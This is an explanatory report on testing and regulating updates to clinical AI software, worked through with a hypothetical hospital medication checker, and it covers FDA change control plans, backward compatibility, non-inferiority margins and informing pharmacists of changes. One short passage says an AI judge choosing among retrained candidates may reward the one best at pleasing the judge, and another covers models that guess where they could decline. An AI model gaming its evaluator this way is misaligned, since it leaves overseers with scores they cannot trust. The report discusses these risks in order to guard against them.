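The update passed easily, but the plan only required evidence that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse on either measure. For a program that finds 41% of cases, a ten-point drop would mean missing about a quarter of the cases it had found. The test used the same 300 patients as the study behind the original authorisation. This allowed a direct comparison of the two versions, and none of the patients were in the training data. However, developers who reuse the same patients for every update may gradually tune the product to them, and the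 FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compared the software alone, so the study does not show whether doctors made better diagnoses with version 2.

### A plan for the medication checker

Suppose the maker of the medication checker applies to the FDA. The foundation model reads each prescription, and a smaller scoring component, which the maker trains itself, decides whether to raise a flag. The application covers dose checks for adults. For children, the checker looks only for allergies and interactions. The maker's plan might contain these entries:

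| Part of the plan | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the scoring component on adult prescriptions from the past two years, at most twice a year, with the same foundation model and inputs |
| Protocol: data | Two pharmacists label each prescription separately; test prescriptions come from hospitals that supplied no training data, and developers cannot open them |
| Protocol: test | The new version catches no more than two percentage points fewer serious errors than version 1 or the version now in use, and raises no more false alarms |
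| Protocol: update | Hospitals receive the results two weeks ahead and choose when to install |
| Impact assessment | Benefit: better checks on newly introduced medicines. Risk: pharmacists face different missed errors, so the maker repeats the practice sessions if more than a tenth of the flags change |

Retraining under these conditions fits the guidance well because the product keeps its purpose, users and inputs, and the maker set the test before seeing any results.

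The test compares each new version with version 1 as well as with its predecessor, as the FDA recommends. Without the comparison with version 1, four updates in a row could each lower the catch rate by two percentage points and still pass, taking it from 80% to 72%. If pharmacists still found half of the missed errors, 28 serious errors a week would reach patients instead of 20.

The maker should also be careful about letting another AI model judge several retrained candidates and pick the best one, because it may get the candidate that is best at getting high scores from that model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for AI judges, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge has selected. The paper says that nobody has yet tested whether its proposals are feasible or useful.

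Dose checks for children do not belong in this plan. Children's doses often depend on weight, so a test on adults' prescriptions would not show whether the checker can spot a tenfold mistake in a baby's dose. The change would also extend dose checks to patients for whom the FDA has not authorised them. If the original application had covered all ages but included few records from children, the maker could have planned to retrain on more children's records, because the authorisation would already cover children.

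### Replacing the foundation model

Replacing the foundation model is the hardest change to classify. Pharmacists would receive the same kind of flags for the same purpose, so the intended use would not change. A maker could also argue that the protocol tests the finished product, and that its results matter more than which model produced them. The Fibresolve plan allowed an entirely new neural network.

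Advance approval could also keep the hospital from losing its checker while the FDA reviews a change. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice and the FDA takes 90 days, the hospital has no checker for at least 30 days, even if the maker applies on the first day. Pharmacists miss 60 serious errors a week working alone and 20 with version 1, so a 30-day gap would let about 170 more serious errors reach patients.

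The main argument against including the replacement is that nobody can describe it in advance. The FDA expects the maker to name the parts that will change and justify each change in design, but the supplier may not have built the next model when the maker applies. The maker also would not know what data the supplier used, so it could not rule out that the new model had been trained on the test prescriptions. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, an authorised plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement".

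Fibresolve is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because its maker trained the new network itself, combined it with the old one and kept version 1 as a fallback. The checker's maker would lose the old model and replace it with one it had no part in training.

An entry that reads "replace the foundation model with its successor" would therefore probably be too broad. A narrower entry is easier to defend. The maker could test the checker with two foundation models, include both results in its application, and plan for a switch from one to the other. The FDA would then know exactly which model would replace the first. After the switch, automatic releases could stop until the hospital had enough clean cases, while pharmacists continued to receive flags. This would nearly double the cost of testing, and it helps only if the two suppliers don't retire their models at about the same time.

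### What the 2026 discussion paper adds

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA says that plans may help with some changes to generative products but that makers may struggle to specify those changes fully in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

One idea is to re-benchmark the product after any change and compare the results with those from before approval. This would suit a foundation model better than a list of planned changes would, since the maker only has to define what the product must still be able to do. But it depends heavily on the tests, because a new model may fail in a way that no one thought to test for.

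The FDA has not decided how much permission each change should need. Arnold & Porter reports that the options range from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorisation before release. The FDA also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

A maker also needs to know when a supplier has changed the model. The law firm Hall Render advises companies to review their contracts for version control, notice of updates, audit rights and contingency plans. A contract can require the supplier to announce changes, but the maker still needs a way to detect unannounced ones.

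The maker of the checker could send the same 200 test prescriptions through it every day and compare the flags with a stored set of results. If random variation in an unchanged model's answers alters about four results a day, an alarm set at ten differences would go off by mistake about three times a year. If an unannounced update changed the result on 8% of prescriptions, the alarm would have a more than 90% chance of going off on the first day. A change that affected only kidney patients could still go undetected, so the 200 should include plenty of dangerous medicines and patients who are hard to prescribe for.

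The FDA has proposed a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A supplier would send the agency confidential information about its model, such as the sources of its training data, its known failures, its health-related test results and its commitments about updates. With the supplier's permission, a product maker could then refer to the file in its own application without seeing its contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

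This would help the FDA more than the maker. A reviewer who read that the model confused two units of measurement could ask for a test of that fault, but the maker could not have designed the test beforehand without the same information. Suppliers may also see little reason to take part, since medical products are likely to be a small share of their business and a file would add work at every update. Hospitals and makers could encourage them by preferring suppliers that file one. A promise in the file to keep each release running for a year would by itself solve much of the problem with the 60 days.

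### Change rules in other fields

Other regulators have also had to decide when a changed system needs a new assessment:

| Rule | Treatment of changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "substantial modification" needs a new assessment, unless the maker defined the change in advance | Duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, or August 2028 inside regulated products |
| EASA (aviation) | Covers models frozen before approval, not models that learn in use | Guidance from 2024, with formal proposals in November 2025 |
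| Annex 22 (EU drug manufacturing) | Would allow only static models in critical uses, and no generative AI | Consultation draft of July 2025 |
| US bank guidance | The timing of validation depends partly on how often and how much a model changes | In force since April 2026; not binding |
| UK medicines regulator | Planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable | Principles agreed with the US and Canada in 2023 |

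The AI Act's exception resembles the FDA's plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail the maker must give. The Act's term "substantial modification" also does not correspond directly to any concept in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, so a maker could face two different tests for the same update. A proposed reform of that regulation would add change control plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* warns that these plans would help only with changes the maker can foresee when applying, and that makers of innovative products often cannot foresee changes that early.

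Aviation and drug manufacturing take the strictest approach, at least for critical functions. A factory can keep the same model for years because it controls the process around the model. A hospital has less control because its patients, medicines and doctors change even if the software stays the same.

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the new guidance, banks usually validate a model before using it, but an urgent business need may justify using it first, with limits or closer monitoring. Banks should also validate models from outside vendors, even if they cannot see the code.

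The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank can therefore use it for a credit-scoring model that changes once a year, but not for a chatbot that may change every month. The Federal Reserve leaves the controls on generative and agentic systems to each bank's own risk management. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about these systems.

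### Whether to freeze the version

Freezing a version keeps the evidence about it valid for longer and gives pharmacists time to learn where it goes wrong. At the example hospital, 6,000 clean cases take ten weeks to collect, so with two major updates a year, pharmacists could spend 20 weeks checking every prescription that the checker would otherwise release alone. Many European makers already sell static models because reassessing each update costs too much, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*.

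But freezing a system does not prevent drift, and a frozen version keeps its known faults. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, regulation could delay improvements that would benefit patients.

The maker can freeze a rented model only until the supplier withdraws it. The maker could instead download a model and run it on its own computers for as long as it likes, but it would then be responsible for security and maintenance, and might have to accept a less capable model. Longer notice of withdrawal is an easier remedy, and Kim's figures suggest that developers use the extra time.

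Whether updating prevents more errors than freezing depends on how quickly the hospital notices a bad version. Suppose the maker releases an update every six months. A good update prevents five more serious errors a week than the version before it, or 130 over the six months. A bad one, like the version with the kidney fault, lets 20 more errors a week reach patients. If four updates out of five are good, those four prevent 520 errors in their first six months. The bad one causes 80 if the hospital withdraws it after four weeks, but 520 if nobody notices for the full six months, which cancels the benefit of the other four.

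A hospital therefore has good reason to accept updates if it can detect a bad version within weeks. Otherwise, it would do better to freeze the version for as long as possible. Two release dates a year would suit most hospitals, with no changes in between except urgent safety and security fixes. The FDA's guidance allows this, because a maker can skip a permitted change without breaching its plan. The maker should schedule the two releases around the supplier's dates for retiring models, so that a replacement is ready before the old model is withdrawn.

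## Testing an update before release

Twice a year, the example hospital has to decide whether a new release of the medication checker should replace the version in use. It can run both versions on the same past prescriptions and compare the share of serious errors they flag, but a version that flags a larger share can still leave patients worse off.

Suppose the test contains 200 serious errors. Version 1 flags 160 of them and the maker's finished version 2 flags 168.

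| Serious errors | Version 2 flags | Version 2 misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 flagged | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Version 1 missed | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Version 2 finds 38 of the 40 errors that version 1 missed, but it misses 30 that version 1 flagged. Those 30 misses are new errors that the update introduced.

Pharmacists have worked with version 1 for months and catch about half of the errors it misses. They have had no reason to look for errors that it always flagged. Each week, version 2 misses 30 of those errors, plus two that version 1 also missed. If the pharmacists catch only a tenth of the 30, or three, and one of the other two, they and version 2 together catch 172 serious errors a week, compared with 180 before. The number reaching patients rises from 20 to 28 a week, even though the software's own detection rate has improved by four percentage points.

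This result depends on the assumption that pharmacists catch a tenth of the new errors. Version 2 would do as well as version 1 if they caught 11 of the 30, or 37%. They would probably improve with practice, but until then the errors they missed would reach real patients.

The same figures show how new errors compare with new successes. When version 2 flags an error that version 1 missed, it prevents only half an error on average, because pharmacists would have caught half of these errors anyway. When it misses an error that version 1 flagged, an average of 0.9 of an error gets through. A new error therefore does 1.8 times as much harm as a new success does good. Version 2 would have needed 54 new successes to make up for its 30 new errors, but version 1 had missed only 40 errors.

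### The compatibility score

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a measure of this problem. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

Here h₁ is the old version, h₂ is the new one, and A is 1 if a version's recommendation for case x is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the fraction of cases the old version gets right that the new version also gets right. A score of 1 means no new errors. Version 2 of the checker scores 130/160, or 0.81.

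Bansal and colleagues tested whether new errors matter to a team by hiring workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to play a game. An AI assistant called Marvin labelled a series of 150 objects as defective or not. For each object, the worker could either accept the label, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on objects that were both blue and square.

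After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which narrowed the old weak spot, for example from blue squares to small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which made mistakes in new places. The compatible update raised workers' scores, but the incompatible one left scores lower than if Marvin had never improved, because workers had to learn its weak spots again.

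The game differed from pharmacy work in two ways that limit what a hospital can conclude from it. The researchers assigned the right answers at random so that nobody could become an expert, whereas a pharmacist may recognise a dangerous dose without help. Workers also learned after each decision whether it had been right. A pharmacist rarely hears about a missed error, so relearning could take much longer. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but the hospital has to measure its size itself.

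Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility after ordinary retraining. They trained models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, retrained them on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. Every retrained model was more accurate by AUC, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a simple statistical model of hospital deaths. Retraining raised its AUC from 0.68 to 0.77, but the retrained version misclassified 60% of the patients whom the old one had classified correctly.

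That figure probably exaggerates the danger for mature products. A new version with a score of 0.40 can be right more often overall only if the old one was right in at most 62.5% of cases, and few hospitals would have bought a product that weak.

### Training a model to keep its successes

A maker can train a model to avoid new errors. Training normally minimises a loss, L, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance:

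L_c = L + λ · D

D is the same loss, counted only for cases the old version got right. The maker chooses λ. If λ is 2, a mistake on one of those cases counts three times as much as a mistake on any other case.

In their tests, moderate values of λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, and higher values reduced accuracy more. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because those probabilities were often unreliable. The longer version of the study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), also presents the method as a way to choose a balance between compatibility and accuracy.

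The checker's maker cannot retrain a foundation model it rents, but it can apply the penalty to the scoring component it trains itself. A version 2 that also flagged 168 errors, but still flagged 156 of the 160 that version 1 flagged, would be much better for the pharmacy. Of the errors it missed, 28 would be familiar to pharmacists and four would be new. The weekly total would be about 182 instead of 172.

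New categories often cause new errors. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that adding categories to an image classifier shrinks the margins between the existing ones, so a small shift can turn a confident right answer into a wrong one. Similarly, a prescription checker updated to flag duplicate prescriptions could stop giving some of its dose warnings. The paper's training method protects the old margins, but the model may then learn the new categories less well.

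Another option is to keep both versions' answers and decide between them case by case. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) proposes replacing an old answer only if the new one is more probable by a set factor, which is the harm of a new error divided by the benefit of a new success. With the pharmacy's factor of 1.8, a new answer with a 60% probability would not replace an old one with 40%. On standard image tests, this approach introduced far fewer new errors than the alternatives, with competitive accuracy.

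Knowing which cases to send back to the old version is harder with language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of new errors in six updates of small open models. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparisons between the two models' probabilities helped more often with code and hard mathematics. They then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. The old model got some cases wrong that the new one had right, so only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Their best signals also need access to a model's internal figures, which a company that rents its model may not have.

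The pharmacy has a simpler choice because a flag only prompts a pharmacist to check. It could run both versions and show a flag if either raises one. This would catch 198 of the 200 errors. If each version raises 840 false alarms and half of them coincide, the total number of flags would rise from 1,000 to 1,458 a week. Reading the extra flags would take about 15 hours a week, and some pharmacists would start dismissing flags by habit. The pharmacy could also run both versions only until the supplier withdrew the old model.

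### Showing that a version is not worse

Version 2's four-point lead could be luck. It comes from the 68 errors on which the versions disagree, 38 in version 2's favour and 30 against. The 95% range for the difference is (8 ± 1.96 × √68) / 200, or about −4 to +12 percentage points.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The hospital fixes the margin before it sees any results and accepts the new version only if the whole range lies above minus that margin. With a margin of five points, version 2 passes because the low end of its range, −4, is above −5.

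The hospital should set the margin according to how many errors it can tolerate reaching patients. A margin of five points would allow ten fewer flags on real errors each week. If pharmacists caught only one of those ten errors themselves, nine more would reach patients, for a total of 29, just under the hospital's limit of 30. At the same rate, a margin of ten points would allow 38.

The maker's change control plan has a stricter margin of two points, which version 2 would fail on a test of 200 errors. If the proportions stayed the same, testing on the hospital's full set of 1,200 past errors would narrow the range to between about +1 and +7, and version 2 would pass easily. The weekly total with pharmacists would still be 172, however, so the catch rate and the new errors need separate tests.

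The hospital should also run the old and new versions on a few thousand correct prescriptions and compare their false alarms, because a version could catch more errors just by flagging more prescriptions.

### Small losses that add up

The maker's plan compares each version with version 1 as well as with its predecessor, because small permitted losses can add up. With a five-point margin and no comparison with version 1, six updates in a row could each lower the catch rate by four percentage points and still pass an accurate test. At two updates a year, the catch rate would fall from 80% to 56% in three years. Even if pharmacists still found half of the missed errors, 44 a week would reach patients.

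Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline that can happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software. At each of 200 steps, a maker proposed a version that was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity (the share of real cases found) or specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared) and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which one got worse. When the policy compared each proposal only with the last approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity fell by about as much.

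Comparing each version only with the first one stopped the slide, but it failed in a second simulation, where the proposed versions improved for a while and then repeatedly declined and recovered. Since each version only had to be about as good as a weak first release, later gains were lost, and sensitivity ended at 74.9%. It ended at 79.9% under a stricter policy that tests each version against every previously approved version. Comparing only with the last version did well in this simulation but had allowed the slide in the first, so neither shortcut is reliable.

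When proposals improved quickly, the strict policy approved them more slowly, and average sensitivity over the period was 75.3%, compared with 77.1% for the policy based only on the last version. Feng and colleagues note that neither the strict policy nor a more lenient variant can control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic rules in between.

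All these policies work best when the cases stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the problem that earlier safeguards against bio-creep lose their guarantee when the mix of patients shifts. In the 2019 simulations, when the better version kept changing with the cases, even the strict policy averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. The hospital should therefore include recent prescriptions in every test.

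Comparing version 5 of the checker with version 1, version 4 and the best version in between would prevent most of the decline. The hospital can make these comparisons even after the old models are retired, as long as it has stored each version's flags on the test prescriptions. If it adds new test cases, it has to run the older versions on them before their models are retired.

### When a test set wears out

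The hospital spent a lot of effort on its 1,200 past errors and will want to test every update on them. Each test gives the maker some information about the errors, so the scores gradually stop measuring real performance.

This can happen without cheating. Suppose a developer builds 20 variants of the checker, all of which truly catch 80% of serious errors, tests them on the same 200 errors and keeps the best. If the variants' results are unrelated, the winner will score about 85% on average, by luck. It will still catch only about 80% of serious errors in new prescriptions.

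*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included several FDA researchers, describes two remedies. The first is to tell the developer only whether a version passed. This reveals very little, whereas a developer who sees which errors the checker missed can tune the next version to them.

The second is to demand stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. With yes-or-no results, a developer's next proposal can depend on every earlier result, so six rounds of testing have 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible tests. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by 63, to about 0.08%, but many good updates would then fail. Feng, Pennello and colleagues reduce these failures in two ways. When an update passes, they transfer its share of the permitted error to later tests, and they account for how successive versions tend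 to resemble each other. In their experiments, the methods approved substantially more good updates and still limited bad approvals.

It is easier for a hospital to keep adding new cases. It could replace a third of the test errors before each update and keep the rest for comparison with earlier versions. The maker would see only the retired third, which its developers could study freely.

A test's answer key can also go out of date. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested language models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules. Epstein published only 30 of the questions, to keep the rest out of future training data. One answer in the key did not match the current guideline, so Epstein had to rescore the models on that question. In a pharmacy, a test that still uses an old dosing guideline could count a correct flag as a false alarm, so a pharmacist should check the answers before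 each round of testing.

### Repeated runs for language models

Random variation in a language model's answers also lowers the compatibility score. If version 1 has an 80% chance of flagging each serious error on each run, comparing two of its runs would give a score of about 0.80, even though nothing had changed. Random variation alone could then explain version 2's score of 0.81. But if version 1 repeats 98% of its own flags, the update caused nearly all of the 30 new errors. The hospital has to compare version 1 with itself before it can interpret a comparison with version 2.

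Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapted a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really changed. He ran each of 2,000 exam questions ten times on the old and new versions of two small open models. For each question, he divided the change in the share of right answers by the change that random variation would typically produce. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counted as a reliable change, which in practice meant a difference of about two right answers in ten.

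The first update raised the average score by 1.6 points, but 10.3% of questions became reliably worse, while 11.0% became reliably better. The second raised it by 2.8 points, with 12.7% of questions reliably worse and 15.3% reliably better. A further check suggested that chance could explain the number of worse results in the second update, but not in the first. When Cacioli compared single runs for the first update, the comparison missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it showed were noise.

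Ten runs on 1,200 errors come to 12,000 readings, little more than the checker does in a normal week. Cacioli estimates that three runs may be enough for a steady model, but each model's steadiness has to be measured. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models predict how 340 people would answer two survey questions, ten times each. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77. The task has little to do with medicine, but the results show that a new model may need more repeats than the old one.

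### What changes between language models

An update can make a model worse in one subject and better in the rest. Of the two models in Cacioli's study, one got worse in physics and the other in law, although both improved in the other three subjects. A law firm that adopted the second model's update for its better average would have got a model that was worse at law.

The hospital should therefore test high-risk groups of prescriptions separately, such as those for children or kidney patients and those for insulin or blood thinners. It should choose only a few groups, in advance. With 20 groups and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the results are independent. Small groups can also look safer than they are. If version 1 flagged 32 errors in kidney patients' prescriptions and version 2 flags all 32 again, version 2 could still miss as many as 9% of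 the errors in this group that version 1 would catch.

Prompts may also stop working as intended when the underlying model changes. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept two prompts fixed while they changed the model. Both prompts asked it to grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, the share of grades that matched human judgement fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with the first prompt and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with the second. A maker that kept its old prompt could therefore see agreement with human judgement rise or fall after an update. Repeated runs with the Gemini models varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so noise does not explain changes of this size.

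Some failures concern the form of the answer. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found Claude versions that returned empty data, wrapped the answer in an extra layer, or wrote in the wrong programming language. If the checker's software expected a flag in one place and the new model put it in another, pharmacists might see no flags at all. In the same test, one model wrote a database function that passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. The paper suggests that the supplier may have changed the model without notice, but with so few runs the difference could equally be random.

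*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically testing a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, prompts, retrieval method or main documents change. The tests look for broken rules, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, but allow the wording to change. For the checker, those rules would include "every flag names a medicine on the prescription".

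Makers can also reduce how much the product relies on what each model learned in training. Epstein asked 28 models each question with and without the text of the relevant rule. Of 791 failures, 684 were questions that the model got wrong without the rule and right with it. A checker that sends its model the current dosing rule with each prescription would probably change less when the model changes. But Epstein always supplied the right rule, and a real product will sometimes retrieve the wrong one.

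### Models that guess

When a checker flags that it is unsure, a pharmacist can review the prescription, but a guess gives no such signal. Models differ greatly in how often they guess. A useful measure takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In Epstein's results, this was about 55% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 81% for Grok 4.6 and 100% for Claude Fable 5.1, which never declined. Epstein ran Haiku through a different service from the other two, which may explain part of its lower rate.

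If those rates carried over to prescriptions, and the model lacked a necessary fact for 100 of them a week, a checker built on Claude Haiku 5.5 would hand over about 45 and one built on Claude Fable 5.1 would hand over none. The rates may not carry over, because a maker can instruct a model to decline more often and the questions test knowledge of Australian rules. The differences are still large enough that a maker changing suppliers should test this first.

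An update can make a model more accurate but also more likely to guess instead of declining to answer. Kimi K3 answered 78.1% of Epstein's questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, but it declined only 1.5% of all questions, compared with 14.7%. Among the questions each model failed to answer correctly, the share it guessed at rose from about 62% to 93%. The newer model still gave slightly fewer wrong answers overall, but a pharmacy that relied on the model to hand over questions to staff would have lost most of those hand-overs.

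A low guessing rate isn't enough, because a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of 0%. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined a fifth of Epstein's questions and answered only 54.7% correctly. The hospital should consider accuracy and guessing together, and its tests should include prescriptions with a missing weight or kidney result, where the only right response is to hand the case over.

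### Accept, hold or reject

If a rule has only two outcomes, the hospital must treat an unclear result as a pass or a failure. Epstein's benchmark has a third outcome for unclear results. A model passes if the whole 95% range of its score lies above the threshold and fails if the whole range lies below it. If the range crosses the threshold, the rule is to test the model on more questions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored 92.7% with a range of 87.1% to 96.0%, which crossed the threshold, so its result was undecided.

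Epstein had set the threshold at 90% and raised it to 95% after seeing results. The change was more cautious, he disclosed it, and the verdict on the best model would be undecided at either threshold. But a hospital under pressure to install an update would be tempted to lower its threshold, so the clinical safety officer should sign the limits before the tests begin.

The hospital's rule could look like this:

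| Measure | Accept | Hold | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of serious errors flagged, against version 1, the current version and the best so far | Whole 95% range above −5 points | Range crosses −5 points | Whole range below −5 points |
| Serious errors expected to reach patients each week, using practice sessions with the new errors | 20 or fewer | 21 to 30 | More than 30 |
| New errors that could kill a patient | None in repeated runs | Some, but a fixed dose rule catches them | Some that nothing else catches |
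| Test cases with a missing fact that the checker hands over | At least 98% | 90% to 97% | Below 90% |

An update's worst test result determines the release decision. Version 2 passes the first test but gets a hold on the second, because 28 errors a week are expected to reach patients. It will therefore be held even if it passes the other two tests. The practice sessions matter most here because they replace the assumed catch rate of a tenth with a measured one.

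Version 1 stays in use during a hold. The maker could retrain the scoring component with a penalty for new errors, or the hospital could test more prescriptions if the results were unclear. The hospital should set the number of extra prescriptions beforehand, as in the trial of automatic releases. The maker can resubmit a rejected version after changing it, but the new test should include some cases that the developers have never seen.

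A hold also needs an end date, because the supplier may withdraw version 1's model after 60 days. The hospital must then choose between version 2 and no checker. Pharmacists alone catch 140 serious errors a week. With version 2 they would catch 172, even if they spotted only a tenth of the 30 errors it newly misses. The hospital should therefore install version 2 with automatic releases switched off, provided it has passed the other tests, and tell the pharmacists which errors it newly misses. If that warning helped them catch half of those errors, the total would rise to 184 a week, four more than with version 1.

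## Telling users what changed and retraining them

Version 2 of the medication checker misses 30 serious errors a week that version 1 caught. It will be an improvement only if pharmacists catch enough of these errors themselves. To do that, they need to know that the checker has changed and which kinds of errors it now misses.

### Whether people notice an update

Mohanty and colleagues tested whether people notice a new version by themselves, using face-recognition software that searches portraits from the American Civil War for other photographs of the same person. They recruited 252 people online, who each did eight searches, or 2,016 in total. For each search, the program picked at random between a model from 2017 and one from 2021, without telling the participant. The old model returned 378 possible matches on average, while the new one returned 20, with the right ones nearer the top.

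After every search but the first, participants said whether they thought the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.87% of the time, slightly below chance. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it had not.

One difficulty was that nearly every search used a different photograph, so the results would have varied anyway. Pharmacists have the same difficulty, because they rarely see the same prescription twice.

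The participants behaved differently with the new model, even though they did not recognise the cause. They spent about 17 seconds less on each search and accepted as matches more of the pictures they compared. Their results improved only slightly. They found 63% of the true matches with the new model and 56% with the old one, and about 81% of the matches they accepted were correct with either model. These figures count only matches that the model had retrieved, so they leave out the benefit of retrieving more true matches.

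Participants who did not know which model was which rated the new one's accuracy at 34 on average and the old one's at 18, on a scale from −100 to 100. Pooled opinions can therefore reveal a difference that individuals do not recognise. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a simple way to collect such opinions, which was to let radiologists click to agree or disagree with the AI's output. This would work for the checker's flags but not for the errors it misses, because a pharmacist who sees no flag has nothing to disagree with.

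Mohanty and colleagues also studied ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photographs. They knew a new model was available, but nobody told them how it differed. For two weeks the users could switch between the models, and each investigated ten photographs. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19.

Their theories about the new model conflicted. One user thought it was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought it looked at hairstyles first. A third believed it read words written on the photographs. Two users found the old model slower, although both models took the same time to retrieve results. Announcing "version 2" to pharmacists without an explanation could lead them to form conflicting theories too, and a pharmacist with the wrong theory might look for errors in the wrong prescriptions.

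### Whether people can judge an update

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked whether people could tell a good update from a bad one. Participants watched an AI agent move around a grid, where it earned points for collecting some coloured balls and lost points for collecting others or entering lava. In each of five rounds, they corrected the agent's mistakes, and the program proposed a replacement chosen to fit those corrections. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

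The analysis covered 280 people in four groups. One group was told only that the agent had changed, and had to accept each update. The other three saw the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. One of these saw a replay of the grid they had just corrected, another saw a random grid, and the last saw a grid where the two agents' scores differed most.

When an update had made the agent worse across 18 test grids, people who saw the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the replay chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, so they kept the worse agent more often than not, despite the warning. The replay showed whether the agent had improved on that one grid, and people took improvement there as a sign that it had improved in general.

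Software companies often demonstrate an update in much the same way, by showing that it fixes a case a customer complained about. If the maker showed pharmacists an overdose that version 1 missed and version 2 flags, the pharmacists could reasonably conclude that version 2 was safer. The demonstration would be accurate, but it would leave out the 30 new errors.

Participants were no more satisfied with the better method, the largest difference, than with the replay (average satisfaction was 4.90 and 4.98, respectively), and they thought the replay was better at showing how their corrections had changed the agent. A hospital that chose its training by asking staff which session they preferred could therefore choose the less effective one.

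Trust is an equally poor guide. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) reports older experiments in which online workers judged whether mushrooms were poisonous (361 people) or whether borrowers would default (394 and 412 people). After 15 cases, the researchers announced an update, and participants judged 15 more. Everyone doing the same task received the same recommendations throughout, and only the reasons shown for the later ones differed between groups.

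Changing the reasons had no reliable effect on how often people followed the advice. In the loan task, however, trust and satisfaction rose when the new reasons fitted what people already believed about borrowers and fell when they did not. In both tasks, people who noticed a bigger change in the reasons tended to think the model had become more accurate, although its recommendations were the same for every group. If version 2 explained its flags more persuasively, pharmacists might trust it more without catching any more errors, so the hospital should measure the errors they catch.

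Nearly all the people in these studies were lay participants doing artificial tasks, and the ten regular users were pursuing a hobby. Pharmacists know far more about prescriptions than the participants knew about mushrooms, so they might recognise a bad update sooner. But they have less time, and they seldom find out which errors they missed. The studies are a good reason to test a notice before relying on it, but they can't be used to predict how many errors it will help pharmacists catch.

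Boeing's 737 MAX had a new automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots' manuals did not describe it. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin after a crash in October 2018, but a second aircraft crashed the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people. The system's design was the main fault, so a better notice might not have prevented either crash. But the first crew had to deal with a system that nobody had told them about.

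### What professionals need to know

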